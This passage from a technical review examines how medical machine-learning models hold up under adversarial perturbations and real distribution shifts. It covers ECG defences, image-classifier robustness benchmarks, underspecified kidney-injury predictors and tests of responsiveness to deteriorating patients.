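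A deliberate attack is possible but difficult. Han and colleagues mention tampering with clinical trials, insurance claims and devices such as defibrillators. They acknowledge that an attacker would need direct access to the data, as Medical Xpress reported in *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020). Wiedeman and Wang consider billing fraud a plausible motive: malware could alter a recording on its way to the model to produce a profitable diagnosis. Proof that nobody has changed the data since the device recorded it would help against that threat, whichever classifier the hospital uses.

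### Defences on PTB-XL and on a second dataset

The most direct defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the network during training and teaches it the correct labels for the attacked recordings:

min over w of the average of [ max over δ of L(f_w(x + δ), y) ]

The inner step finds the perturbation δ that most harms the current network, and the outer step adjusts the network's weights w to reduce that harm. Han and colleagues object that this protects only against the attacks used in training.

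*CPR* (Jia and Liao, 2025) proposes a defence that tries to restrict the network to the heartbeat itself. A mask marks the P wave, the main spike and the T wave, and training pushes one encoder to represent what lies inside the mask and a second to represent the background. Jia and Liao compared CPR with five alternatives on PTB-XL, a German dataset, using Han and colleagues' smooth attack. They then applied CPR and the undefended network, without retraining, to Chapman-Shaoxing, a Chinese dataset. The table gives F1-scores.

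| Method | PTB-XL | PTB-XL, attacked | Chapman-Shaoxing | Chapman-Shaoxing, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.796 | 0.532 | 0.546 | 0.392 |
| CPR | 0.793 | 0.632 | 0.541 | 0.437 |
| Adversarial training | 0.795 | 0.712 | not tested | not tested |
| Randomised smoothing | 0.802 | 0.632 | not tested | not tested |
| Median smoothing | 0.796 | 0.541 | not tested | not tested |
| CardioDefense (denoising) | 0.801 | 0.384 | not tested | not tested |

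Adversarial training did best under attack, although it was trained on the same attack that Jia and Liao used in the test. They reject it mainly because it requires a lot of computation. CardioDefense did worse than no defence, probably because a denoiser keeps smooth waves, which look like signal.

The Chapman-Shaoxing columns matter most for patients. The undefended network's score fell by 0.250 on this second dataset, nearly as much as it fell under attack on PTB-XL (0.264). CPR recovered 0.100 of the loss from the attack but none of the loss from the change of dataset. Differences in labelling and in the mix of diagnoses may explain part of the 0.250, but they would affect both networks. If the fine details that the attack exploits had also caused the failure on the second dataset, a defence that reduced dependence on them should have helped there too. The result is therefore evidence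 against a shared cause, but it doesn't rule one out because it comes from one defence and one pair of datasets.

It is also doubtful that the heartbeat mask produced the gain. In a separate set of runs, a network with the mask alone scored 0.533 under attack, almost the same as the undefended network. A basic version with two encoders scored 0.608 and the full system 0.613. CPR's training also includes a one-step attack and penalizes any resulting change in the heartbeat encoder's output, so some of its resistance may come from this form of adversarial training.

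### Guarantees from added noise

The evidence for adversarial training and CPR comes only from tests, and a stronger attack might succeed more often. Randomised smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee of robustness, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved the first tight guarantee for this method. It works with any classifier. The developer makes many copies of a recording, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and takes the diagnosis that the classifier gives most often.

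*Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) sets out the steps for the guarantee. A first batch of noisy copies identifies the most common diagnosis. A second batch gives p, a cautious lower estimate of how often the classifier returns that diagnosis. If p is one half or less, the method abstains. Otherwise, with high confidence, no perturbation shorter than R can change the majority diagnosis:

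R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Length here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the samples.

For an ECG, that definition means the guarantee covers only very small changes. Suppose σ is half the signal's standard deviation and 90% of the noisy copies get the same diagnosis. Then R is 0.5 × 1.28, or 0.64 standard deviations. A ten-second, twelve-lead ECG sampled 500 times a second contains 60,000 values. If an attacker changes all of them by the same amount, the length of the change is about 245 times that amount, so the guarantee covers only 0.0026 standard deviations per sample. The slow drift in *TRACE* has a length of about 173 standard deviations, about 270 times the guaranteed radius. More noise would increase R for a given p, but it also makes the diagnosis harder. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training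 and Certification* (2022) describes work that found an inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness in smoothed models.

The guarantee is also only that the diagnosis will stay the same, even if it was wrong to begin with. Recordings from a different hospital are not small perturbations of the training data, so a certificate cannot establish that the model is accurate on them. Jia and Liao state that CPR "matches the certified robustness" of randomised smoothing, but the two only have the same F1-score under one attack, and no certified radius is reported for CPR. They argue in their appendix that the ideal encoder ignores changes outside the heartbeat mask, but the smooth attack can also change samples inside it.

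### Ensembles that can refer cases to a doctor

Wiedeman and Wang combined several networks so that disagreement between them could reveal an unreliable diagnosis. They encouraged the networks to learn different features by penalising correlation between their internal representations and by giving them different frequency bands of the signal. On the 2017 PhysioNet data, the smooth attack at Han and colleagues' strength lowered the accuracy of an ordinary ensemble from 83.8% to 68.9%. That is a net loss of about 18% of the correct diagnoses, compared with 74% for Han and colleagues' single network. At five times the strength, the ensemble's accuracy was 3.3%.

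The diversified ensemble's accuracy under the strong attack was 3.9%, no better than the ordinary ensemble's. But it flagged 67% of its errors as uncertain, averaged over all possible thresholds, compared with 17% for the ordinary ensemble. On unaltered recordings, it flagged only 20% of its errors. A hospital that referred uncertain cases to a doctor would therefore catch many attacked recordings but miss most of the ensemble's errors on unaltered ones.

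In Wiedeman and Wang's study, adversarial training reduced an ensemble's accuracy on unaltered recordings in the twelve-lead CPSC 2018 dataset from 80.3% to 58.4%. Jia and Liao did not see such a drop in theirs. Wiedeman and Wang think their networks were too small to learn both the ordinary task and resistance to attack. They trained and tested within each dataset and left shifts between datasets to future work.

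### Attacks that fail for the wrong reason

A model can also appear robust because its gradients mislead the attacker. CASLCNet combines adversarial training with a final stage that limits how much its output can change when its input changes. Chen, Si and colleagues report a "robust accuracy" of 91.0% under PGD on MIT-BIH, but the unweighted average across their six attack strengths is 72.6%, and accuracy at the highest strength is 23.2%.

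On CPSC 2018, accuracy rose from 84.9% to 86.4% as the smooth attack grew stronger. At a limit of 0.01, 100 steps of PGD left accuracy at 84.9%, while 100 steps of a PGD variant with momentum reduced it to 61.3%. A working attack should not improve a model's accuracy, and two such similar attacks should not differ by 24 points. A likely cause is the model's final stage, where each unit's output depends only on the largest of many differences, so the gradient passes through one feature at a time and gives the attacker little information about the others. Chen, Si and colleagues also trained and tested CASLCNet separately on each dataset, so its performance at another hospital is unknown.

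Testers can check for misleading gradients with a black-box attack, which uses only the model's outputs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for six large pretrained forecasting models on eight datasets in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready*. PGD increased the error of one model, TimeMoE, by no more than 25% on six of the datasets. A black-box method that tries one change after another and keeps those that increase the error did more damage to TimeMoE on all eight datasets, without using gradients. For example, on a series of daily births in the United States, the black-box attack increased TimeMoE's error by 160%, while PGD increased it by 81%.

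PGD increased the error of another model, TimesFM, by 15 to 49 times the original amount, depending on the dataset. UniTS was much more stable, and its error on the births data rose by only 6%. However, the perturbations were not always small. Their limits ranged from 0.25 to 1 for data scaled to a standard deviation of 1, while the random noise in *TRACE* had a typical size of 0.2.

The births series is the only health data in the study, so the results show little about how these models would handle vital signs or ECGs. Work on protecting such models has also been mostly in other fields. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026), for example, defends TimesFM and two other forecasters against tampering with electricity meters.

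### Adversarial training for patients with little data

Yang, Peracchio and colleagues (2025), in *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, used adversarial perturbations to improve performance on ordinary recordings. Their model detects weak pumping of the heart in patients at a large American children's hospital. They trained it on the full set of 124,265 ECGs and, to imitate a smaller hospital, on a random 10% of them. They tested every version on the same 54,230 unaltered ECGs.

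Perturbations were generated only for the 30% of training recordings on which the model was least certain. They were made with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a recording and then reconstructs it. The attacker changes the compressed version, so the reconstruction tends to resemble a plausible ECG.

With the full training set, adversarial training made little difference. It helped most in patients with pacemakers, who contributed only 2.2% of the training recordings and whose ECGs show the device's pulses more than the heart's own rhythm. In detecting severe weakness in this group, the model trained on 10% of the data had an AUROC of 0.59. Adversarial training raised it to 0.67, close to the 0.69 of the model trained on the full set. When Yang and colleagues perturbed the voltages directly, the AUROC was 0.63, about half the gain from the more realistic changes.

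An AUROC of 0.67 is still too low to rely on, but this is a gain on unaltered recordings, which CPR did not achieve on Chapman-Shaoxing. However, all the recordings came from one hospital. Yang and colleagues used the 10% sample because privacy rules made it hard to obtain children's ECGs from smaller hospitals, but a random sample reproduces only a small hospital's shortage of data, not its different equipment or patients.

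## Image classifiers: whether synthetic tests predict results on real shifts

The large comparison that is missing for ECG models already exists for image classifiers. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 models in 213 conditions to find out whether the models that best withstand artificial changes also do best on new, unaltered photographs. All the models classify images from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories that researchers have long used as a common test.

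Of these models, 78 were standard models trained on the usual ImageNet training set without any technique aimed at robustness. Most of the others used such a technique, like adversarial training, or were trained on far more images.

Taori and colleagues call a shift natural if it uses only unmodified images, and they tested seven. ImageNetV2 repeats the procedure used for the original ImageNet test set, and ObjectNet shows objects in a variety of scenes. Two sets contain single video frames, and two more tests check whether a model stays correct on neighbouring frames that look the same to a person. The last set, ImageNet-A, contains photographs that a particular model misclassified. The synthetic shifts include the PGD attack, which Han and colleagues adapted for ECGs, and 38 corruptions such as noise, blur and simulated fog.

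### Effective robustness

A model's accuracy on shifted images is a poor measure of its robustness, because models that are more accurate on ordinary images tend to be more accurate on shifted ones too. In an example from Taori and colleagues, model A is correct on 80% of ordinary images and 75% of shifted ones, while model B is correct on 90% and 76%. Model B is slightly more accurate after the shift, but its accuracy fell by 14 points, compared with 5 for model A.

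To separate robustness from general ability, they first plotted the standard models' accuracy on shifted images against their accuracy on ordinary ones. The points lie close to a straight line once both accuracies are converted to logits, where logit(a) = ln(a / (1 − a)) is the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. The line explains practically all the variation between models on ImageNetV2 (r² = 1.00) and 95% of it on ObjectNet. Its equation is:

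logit(β(x)) = m · logit(x) + c

Here β(x) is the shifted accuracy to expect from a standard model whose ordinary accuracy is x, and m and c are the fitted slope and intercept. The effective robustness of a model f is the difference between its actual and expected accuracy on shifted images:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Suppose m is 1 and c is −0.69, so the shift halves the ratio of right to wrong answers. Model A gets four ordinary images right for each one it gets wrong, so the line predicts a ratio of two to one on the shifted images, or 66.7% accuracy. Model B gets nine right for each one wrong, so the line predicts 4.5 to one, or 81.8%.

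| | Ordinary accuracy | Expected after the shift | Actual | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 66.7% | 75% | +8.3 points |
| Model B | 90% | 81.8% | 76% | −5.8 points |

High effective robustness does not make a model useful, because a technique can raise it while lowering accuracy on both the original and the shifted images. Taori and colleagues therefore also measured relative robustness, the change a technique makes to the same model's accuracy on shifted images. On one test of neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but adversarial training lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50 models by an average of 8.5 points.

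### No synthetic test tracks all the real shifts

Accuracy on corrupted images was a poor predictor of robustness on the new photographs in ImageNetV2. A ResNet-50 trained with two strong forms of image distortion, DeepAugment and AugMix, averaged 58.3% accuracy on corrupted images, compared with 41.6% for the standard ResNet-50. But its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was −0.1 points. The model with the highest effective robustness on ImageNetV2, 2.1 points, was a ResNet-152 trained on about 11,000 image categories instead of 1,000. It averaged 47.3% on corrupted images, compared with 47.8% for the standard ResNet-152.

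Only training on more data helped on several natural shifts, and it did not always help. For example, one network trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.2 percentage points on ImageNetV2.

The table gives some of the correlations between effective robustness on synthetic shifts and on natural shifts. Unlike rank correlations, they measure how closely the two quantities follow a straight line. Taori and colleagues left out the standard models because effective robustness is measured relative to a baseline fitted to those models.

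| Synthetic test | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | Single video frames | Neighbouring video frames | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of corruptions | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| Average of PGD attacks | −0.04 | −0.19 | 0.30 | 0.84 | −0.12 |
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Fog | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.04 | −0.64 | 0.04 |
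| JPEG compression | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.03 |

No synthetic test in the table correlates strongly with every real shift. Resistance to PGD attacks correlates strongly with consistency between neighbouring video frames, which makes sense because both require predictions to stay stable under changes a person would barely notice. But PGD resistance has almost no correlation with accuracy on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet, which contain new photographs rather than slightly altered versions of existing ones.

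The individual coefficients are not very reliable. The brightness row comes from images that were saved as compressed files after their brightness was changed. When the testers changed the brightness in memory, without compression, the correlation with ObjectNet fell from 0.48 to 0.11. The full table also has about 300 coefficients, so the highest ones are probably due in part to chance.

Even if accuracy under a synthetic corruption correlates with accuracy under a real shift, training against the corruption may not help with the shift. Taori and colleagues' set includes a model trained on images with altered colour saturation. It lost 1 point of accuracy under such alterations, while a comparable model without that training lost 12. Between neighbouring video frames, however, the two models lost 18 and 19 points respectively.

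### Choosing the corruptions more carefully

Taori and colleagues left open the possibility that a smaller set of corruptions predicts results on real shifts well, even if an average over many corruptions does not. In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) searched 40 candidate corruptions for sets that predict better.

They began by measuring how far two corruptions test the same thing. If they do, training a network on one should also protect it against the other. Let g₁₂ be the improvement on corruption 2 from training on corruption 1, measured as the rise in the share of its clean accuracy that the network keeps. The overlap between the two is then:

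O = max(0, ½ (g₁₂ / g₂₂ + g₂₁ / g₁₁))

For example, suppose a standard network keeps 50% of its accuracy under blur, a network trained on blur keeps 90%, and one trained on noise keeps 70%. Training on noise then gives half the protection of training on blur, so the first fraction is 0.5. If the second fraction is 0.3, the overlap is 0.4.

Laugros and colleagues grouped corruptions with similar patterns of overlap into six categories. Five clearly correspond to spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artefacts and colour distortions, while the sixth is a mixture. To check the categories, they measured how much accuracy 21 other models lost under each corruption. These losses had an average correlation of 0.67 between corruptions in the same category and 0.10 between corruptions in different categories, which is good evidence that the categories are real.

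They then drew 1,000 random sets of corruptions for each design in the table below and correlated the 21 models' losses on each set with their losses on five natural test sets: ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A, a set of sketches and a set of artistic renditions.

| Categories | Corruptions from each | Total | Average correlation with natural sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 0.668 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 0.694 |
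| 6 | 1 | 6 | 0.716 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 0.720 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 0.740 |
| 6 | 3 | 18 | 0.748 |

With the number of corruptions held constant, sets that covered more categories gave better predictions. Predictions were also better when the categories were balanced. When Laugros and colleagues replaced corruptions in the sets of twelve so that some categories dominated, the average fell from 0.740 to as low as 0.680. The two established benchmarks they tested, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P, both averaged lower than the best design. The better of the two averaged 0.702 and the other 0.650.

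Laugros and colleagues derived the categories only from the corruptions, so they did not simply tune their selection to the natural sets. But the gains are small for a sample of 21 models. A correlation of 0.75 would have a 95% interval from about 0.47 to 0.89 even if the models were unrelated, and 15 of them are modified versions of the other six. On ImageNetV2, both established benchmarks predicted better (0.857 and 0.920, against 0.785 for their selection).

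### How both findings can be true

Most of the disagreement probably comes from how robustness is measured. Laugros and colleagues define it as the loss of accuracy, which depends on the model's original accuracy. On the illustrative line above, a standard model with 80% ordinary accuracy loses 13.3 points and one with 90% loses 8.2, although neither has any effective robustness. If accuracy under a synthetic corruption follows a similar line, the losses from the corruption and from the natural shift will correlate strongly because better models lose less on both.

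Laugros and colleagues acknowledge that comparing accuracy losses requires models with similar accuracy on ordinary images, and state that theirs meet this condition. That is hard to accept, because Taori and colleagues measured very different accuracies on ordinary images for three of the model types in the set: 69.8% for a ResNet-18, 84.2% for a large network pretrained on Instagram photographs, and 62.4% for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Under corruption, the ResNet-18 lost about 35 percentage points and the Instagram model 21.

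An earlier study by Gu and colleagues suggests how large this effect could be. It found correlations near 0.95 between a model's consistency across video frames and its accuracy under colour changes. In Taori and colleagues' data, the corresponding figures range from 0.1 to 0.5 after correction for ordinary accuracy. Taori and colleagues also used more carefully checked videos, so the correction may not account for the whole difference.

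The choice of natural shift also matters. ImageNet-R consists of renditions of objects, such as paintings and sculptures. The correlation between effective robustness on ImageNet-R and robustness to corruptions is only 0.35 across all the non-standard models, but 0.76 among models that use a robustness technique other than adversarial training. The ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, which gained nothing useful on ImageNetV2, has an effective robustness of 10.2 points on ImageNet-R. The difference may arise because distorted training images resemble paintings more than they do new photographs.

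On ImageNetV2, a model's ordinary accuracy predicts its score on the new data almost perfectly and requires no extra testing, so a synthetic test is only worth running if it improves on that prediction. Taori and colleagues' stricter measure, which corrects for ordinary accuracy, is therefore better for judging synthetic tests than uncorrected correlations, although someone who only wants the model with the best score on new data could reasonably use the latter.

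More recent work has not settled the question. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) studied models that assign every pixel of a street scene to a category such as road or car. They compared the models' scores on 15 synthetic corruptions with scores on photographs taken at night and in real fog, rain and snow. They found a correlation of 0.759 between the average score across the synthetic corruptions and the score on the real photographs, and concluded that researchers need not collect real images for such tests. But they did not correct for performance on clean images, so the figure has the same weakness as Laugros and colleagues' figures.

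The results for single corruptions are more informative. Synthetic snow predicted scores in real snow well (0.867), but synthetic fog predicted scores in real fog poorly (0.349), and changes in brightness predicted scores at night even less well (0.270). Synthetic frost, made by laying a picture of frost over the image, predicted scores in real fog better than synthetic fog did (0.680). Naming a corruption after a real condition, or designing it to look like one, therefore doesn't guarantee that it causes the same errors. Simulated breathing drift or loose electrodes in an ECG may likewise cause different errors from the real ones.

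### ImageNet-A and the bias of filtering with one model

Testers can avoid the problem of imitation by collecting real images that are hard to classify. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced this approach for image classifiers. Its method, adversarial filtration, removes the images that an existing model classifies correctly. The remaining images, called natural adversarial examples, are the equivalent of natural hard cases among ECGs.

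Hendrycks and colleagues chose 200 ImageNet categories in which a mistake would be glaring, and downloaded photographs that users of sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr had labelled. Two versions of ResNet-50 classified ten crops of each photograph. The researchers deleted a photograph if either network classified any crop correctly, or gave the correct category a confidence above 15%. To keep the errors varied, they kept at most 15 examples of any one confusion, such as a Persian cat taken for a lynx. Finally, graduate students spent several months picking out clear images that belonged to only one category.

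For the dragonfly images in ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues started with 81,413 photographs. Keeping only those the networks misclassified left 8,925, and limiting repeated confusions reduced these to 1,452. The students kept 80, about one in a thousand of the original photographs. The finished set has 7,500 images across all classes, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people classify about 90% of them correctly.

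A new ResNet-50, trained from scratch, classified only 2.2% of the photographs correctly, although ordinary classifiers usually reach at least 90% on normal images of the same categories. DenseNet-121, which has a different design, also scored about 2%. Many models therefore share the weaknesses behind these errors, such as relying on colour, texture or background. Methods that help against synthetic changes did little. Adversarial training reduced the ResNet-50's score to 1.7%, and AugMix raised it to 3.8%. Changing the network's design helped more, and a transformer called DeiT-base achieved the study's best result, 28.2%.

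Filtering a test set to keep only the images one model gets wrong makes the test unfair to that model. If two models each classify 90% of photographs correctly and the test set contains only the first model's errors, the first model scores zero. The second scores 90% if its errors are unrelated to the first's, and zero if they are exactly the same. A score on the filtered set therefore reflects both how good a model is and how much it differs from the model used for filtering.

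Taori and colleagues found clear evidence of bias in ImageNet-A, which was filtered to keep images that ResNet-50 misclassified. Models with lower ordinary accuracy than ResNet-50 scored near chance (0.5% for 200 categories) on ImageNet-A. Above ResNet-50's accuracy, the slope rose sharply, and each extra percentage point on ordinary images came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Accuracy improved much more slowly on natural test sets collected without such a filter. They conclude that adversarial filtration does not necessarily produce a harder shift, and they calculated effective robustness using separate linear fits for models below and above ResNet-50's accuracy.

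SWAG, a language test, was filtered in a similar way. When it appeared, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later, a new model, BERT, scored 86%. Filtering with several unrelated models, and leaving those models out of the final ranking, would reduce the bias.

A set of hard ECGs collected in this way would also include mislabelled cases, because a correct model appears wrong when the label is wrong. Suppose a classifier with two possible answers is right 90% of the time, 5% of the labels are wrong, and the two kinds of error are unrelated. The model and the label would disagree in 14% of cases: 9.5% where only the model is wrong and 4.5% where only the label is. Almost a third of the "hard" cases would therefore be mislabelled. Graduate students could remove such cases from ImageNet-A by looking at the pictures, but cardiologists would have to check the ECGs.

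### How much clinical evidence exists

No study found so far measures, across many ECG, vital-sign or hospital-record models, whether those more robust to synthetic changes are also more robust to real shifts. Avati and Seneviratne noted in *BEDS-Bench* (2021) that robustness research had concentrated on images and largely neglected hospital records. Recent ECG studies compare few models. *TRACE* compares ten, and Jia and Liao tested only two on a second dataset.

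The closest evidence for ECGs comes from a comparison of RELAY with seven other foundation models, in which scores on a simulated single lead predicted handheld-device scores better than twelve-lead scores did. The published figures give a partial rank correlation of about 0.50 between simulated-lead and device scores after controlling for twelve-lead scores, an adjustment similar in spirit to effective robustness. This suggests that the synthetic test adds some information, but with eight models the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

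Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) ran the closest study on bedside data, *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*. They predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of data on 30,680 intensive-care patients across the United States. A model trained in the Midwest, West and Northeast reached an AUROC of 0.879 in the South, compared with 0.852 for a model trained in the South itself, so the real change of region did no visible harm.

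Zhang and colleagues then created their own shifts. In one, they gave the model an extra input: the patient's true outcome, deliberately reversed for some patients. The input was wrong for 10% of patients on average in the training regions and for 90% in the South. The AUROC in the South fell to 0.305, far worse than guessing, because the model had learned to rely on the extra input. When the input was wrong for half of the training patients, and therefore useless, the AUROC was 0.865.

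The constructed test is good at exposing reliance on a misleading input, but the testers added that input themselves. Its result did not indicate how the model would perform in the real South. Zhang and colleagues tried eight training methods, and the methods' scores under the harshest version of the test had a rank correlation of about −0.13 with their scores in the real South. This correlation means little, because the eight scores in the real South ranged only from 0.856 to 0.879, and repeated runs of a single method varied by a similar amount.

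It is also unclear whether clinical models' accuracy on ordinary and shifted data fits a line closely enough to calculate effective robustness. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, tested 19 types of model on 15 tasks, including sepsis, death in intensive care and readmission to hospital. Pooled across all the tasks, accuracy on ordinary data and accuracy on shifted data had a correlation of 0.81. Because tasks that are easy before a shift tend to be easy afterwards, this correlation does not establish that the best of several sepsis models will remain the best after a shift.

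Much of the lost accuracy in Gardner and colleagues' study was also associated with changes in how common the outcome was. Accuracy on unshifted data and this change together explained 99% of the variation in accuracy on shifted data. Some of this is arithmetic, because a model that never predicts death is less accurate where deaths are more common, even though it is no worse at telling who will die. A clinical version of effective robustness would be better based on AUROC, with a separate line fitted for each task and shift.

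A model's accuracy on its original data may not always predict its accuracy on shifted data. *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* (2022) compares three models that predict the use of health services from an American health survey. Their accuracy was nearly identical on data from 2015, but on data from later years LightGBM did substantially worse while the other two remained stable. The weak relationship between twelve-lead and handheld scores in the RELAY comparison also suggests this.

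*Same path, different walk* (2026) measures, for each patient, how much one step of an ECG network can amplify a small change in the network's internal representation of that patient. This amplification varies little between patients in one model, BVIT, so the paper argues from theory that a robustness measurement on BVIT's test patients is informative about other groups. The argument does not apply to the standard transformer, where amplification varies more. The reasoning is sensible if new patients resemble the test patients, but a different recorder or hospital could produce signals outside the range that the test covered. Only results from other hospitals could confirm the argument.

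Measuring performance at another hospital is harder than measuring it on photographs. People had checked the labels in Taori and colleagues' natural test sets, so an ideal classifier would show no large accuracy gap. In hospital records, a label may exist only if a doctor ordered a test. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) examines this problem with a model trained at one American hospital to predict abnormal blood results, such as raised troponin, a sign of heart damage. At three other hospitals, results exist only for patients who were tested, and those patients differ from the rest. Correcting for only the change of hospital or only the missing results can misstate how well the model works there.

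The image studies show clinical testers how to check whether a synthetic test predicts performance on real shifts better than ordinary test performance alone, though they do little to settle the question for clinical models. Testers can also choose changes that reproduce the shift they expect, such as removing leads to imitate a portable ECG. Until the check succeeds for a given task, a good score under added noise is weak evidence that a model will perform well at another hospital. Hospital-record models routinely lose performance when they move between institutions, according to *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026), which still describes testing on outside data as the gold standard.

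## Hospital-record models given constructed patients

A developer who has no records from a second hospital can still edit the records at hand, using clinical knowledge to decide what to change. Moving a whole admission by six hours, or giving a stable patient a dangerous heart rate, would exceed any limit on the size of an adversarial perturbation. But a doctor can still say that a good model should ignore the first change and react to the second. Zhao and colleagues classify such tests as structured and constructed.

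### Fifteen kidney-injury models with nearly the same score

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that often develops during a hospital stay. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) trained 15 recurrent networks to predict it up to 48 hours ahead. A recurrent network reads a record one time step at a time, updating a summary of what it has read so far. The records came from 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs and were grouped into six-hour blocks.

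All 15 networks had the same training data and overall design. They differed only in the type of cell, the unit that updates the running summary, and in the random seed, which determines the starting weights. Each of the three cell types was trained with five seeds. On held-out records, the networks scored between 34.59 and 36.61 out of 100 on a version of AUPRC adjusted for how common kidney injury is. Most developers would treat such models as interchangeable and keep whichever scored highest.

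D'Amour and colleagues then edited the test records in two ways, based on how hospitals order blood tests. Staff measure most patients' creatinine in the morning, as part of a broad routine panel. They take extra samples at other hours from patients who need closer watching, often with a narrower panel. The hour of a test and the tests that accompany it therefore partly reflect how worried the staff are, although kidney injury was about equally common at all times of day. D'Amour and colleagues call such signals operational rather than physiological.

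The first edit moved every entry in a patient's record by the same number of hours, so a morning sample might appear to come from the evening. The second also deleted blood tests not directly relevant to diagnosing kidney injury. Both edits left the creatinine values unchanged, so a model that relied on the state of the kidneys should have given much the same predictions as before.

The networks' scores fell and spread further apart, especially when the two edits were combined. Cell type and random seed both affected how far a network's score fell. D'Amour and colleagues looked more closely at two networks with the same cell type and different seeds. The edits changed both networks' predicted risks, but one network was far more sensitive than the other.

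They also counted how often an edit moved a patient across a network's alarm threshold. The two networks differed in how many decisions changed in each direction, and most of the changes affected different patients or times. If a hospital rescheduled its blood tests, which patients lost their alarms would therefore depend partly on a random number with no clinical meaning.

### Why a held-out score cannot choose between them

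D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. A simplified example shows why the held-out score cannot separate them. Suppose a network calculates a patient's risk from a physiological signal a and an operational signal b:

risk = w · a + (1 − w) · b

If a and b are equal in every record, the risk equals a whatever the value of w. Training therefore doesn't determine w, so its value can depend on the random seed. Suppose both signals are 0.6 for one patient, and we edit the record to lower b to 0.1.

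| Network | w | Risk, original record | Risk, edited record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

With an alarm threshold of 0.4, only network A still raises an alarm. Testing on more held-out patients from the same hospital would not have revealed this difference, because the two signals agree in those patients too. In real records, the signals are correlated but not identical, so the held-out scores differ slightly, but the differences can be too small to guide a choice between the networks.

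D'Amour and colleagues also use a standard epidemic model to illustrate the problem. Early on, infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the number of people each patient infects per day and D is the number of days a patient stays infectious. A growth rate of 0.2 per day fits both β = 0.4 with D = 5 and β = 0.3 with D = 10. Testing on held-out early days would not distinguish the two versions, because both predict those days correctly. At the peak, however, the first version has 15% of the population infected at once and the second has 30%.

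Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* notes that a model's behaviour in use can vary between training runs even after developers have dealt with badly curated data and tasks that don't match the application.

In the kidney results, networks with nearly equal held-out scores relied on the timing and choice of tests to different degrees. A developer could therefore run the edits on all 15 networks and keep the least sensitive one with little loss in ordinary performance. The edits cannot show whether that network would do better at another hospital. Where ordering habits stay the same, the operational signals are useful, as Ill and colleagues found when they predicted deaths from the pattern of measurements alone.

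### Models that fail to react to dangerous readings

A model can also fail by not responding when a patient's condition worsens. Pias, Yao and colleagues tested for this in "Low Responsiveness of Machine Learning Models to Critical or Deteriorating Health Conditions" (*Communications Medicine*, 2025). They created test cases by altering some of the measurements in public data on intensive-care and cancer patients, according to Axios' *AI failed to detect critical health conditions* (2025). They tested several kinds of models that the medical literature often cites for predicting deterioration.

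Virginia Tech's account of the study, *Machine learning models fail to detect key health deteriorations* (2025), adds that doctors guided the evaluation, which covered four datasets and two tasks. The tasks were predicting death in hospital and predicting five-year outcomes in breast and lung cancer. Some test patients were time series, so the model received a sequence of readings instead of a single abnormal one.

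The team generated some of the cases by gradient ascent, the same kind of search used in the PGD attack on ECGs. A tester looking for critical patients can change the measurements much more than an attacker would, because the correct label is meant to change. The team also drew activation maps, in which colour changes show how strongly a neural network responds as a patient gets worse.

The models that predicted death in hospital recognised an average of 34% of the critical conditions, which the university calls "injuries". The team found similar weaknesses in the cancer models.

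These results are strong evidence of a blind spot, but Virginia Tech overstates them by saying that 66% of critical injuries in hospitals would go unnoticed. The figure is a share of test cases whose conditions and severity the researchers chose, so the share among real patients could be much lower or higher. In a real ward, staff would also notice some of the patients a model missed, either on their own or through other alarms.

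Deciding what counts as a miss is also difficult, because a dangerous condition does not always make death probable. Suppose 30 of every 100 patients with a certain combination of readings die. A well-calibrated model should give them a risk of 30%, about two and a half times the average for the intensive-care patients in Ill and colleagues' MIMIC-IV data. A tester who expected a risk above 50% would count that correct prediction as a failure. But a model that gave these patients the same risk as everyone else would be wrong whatever threshold the tester chose.

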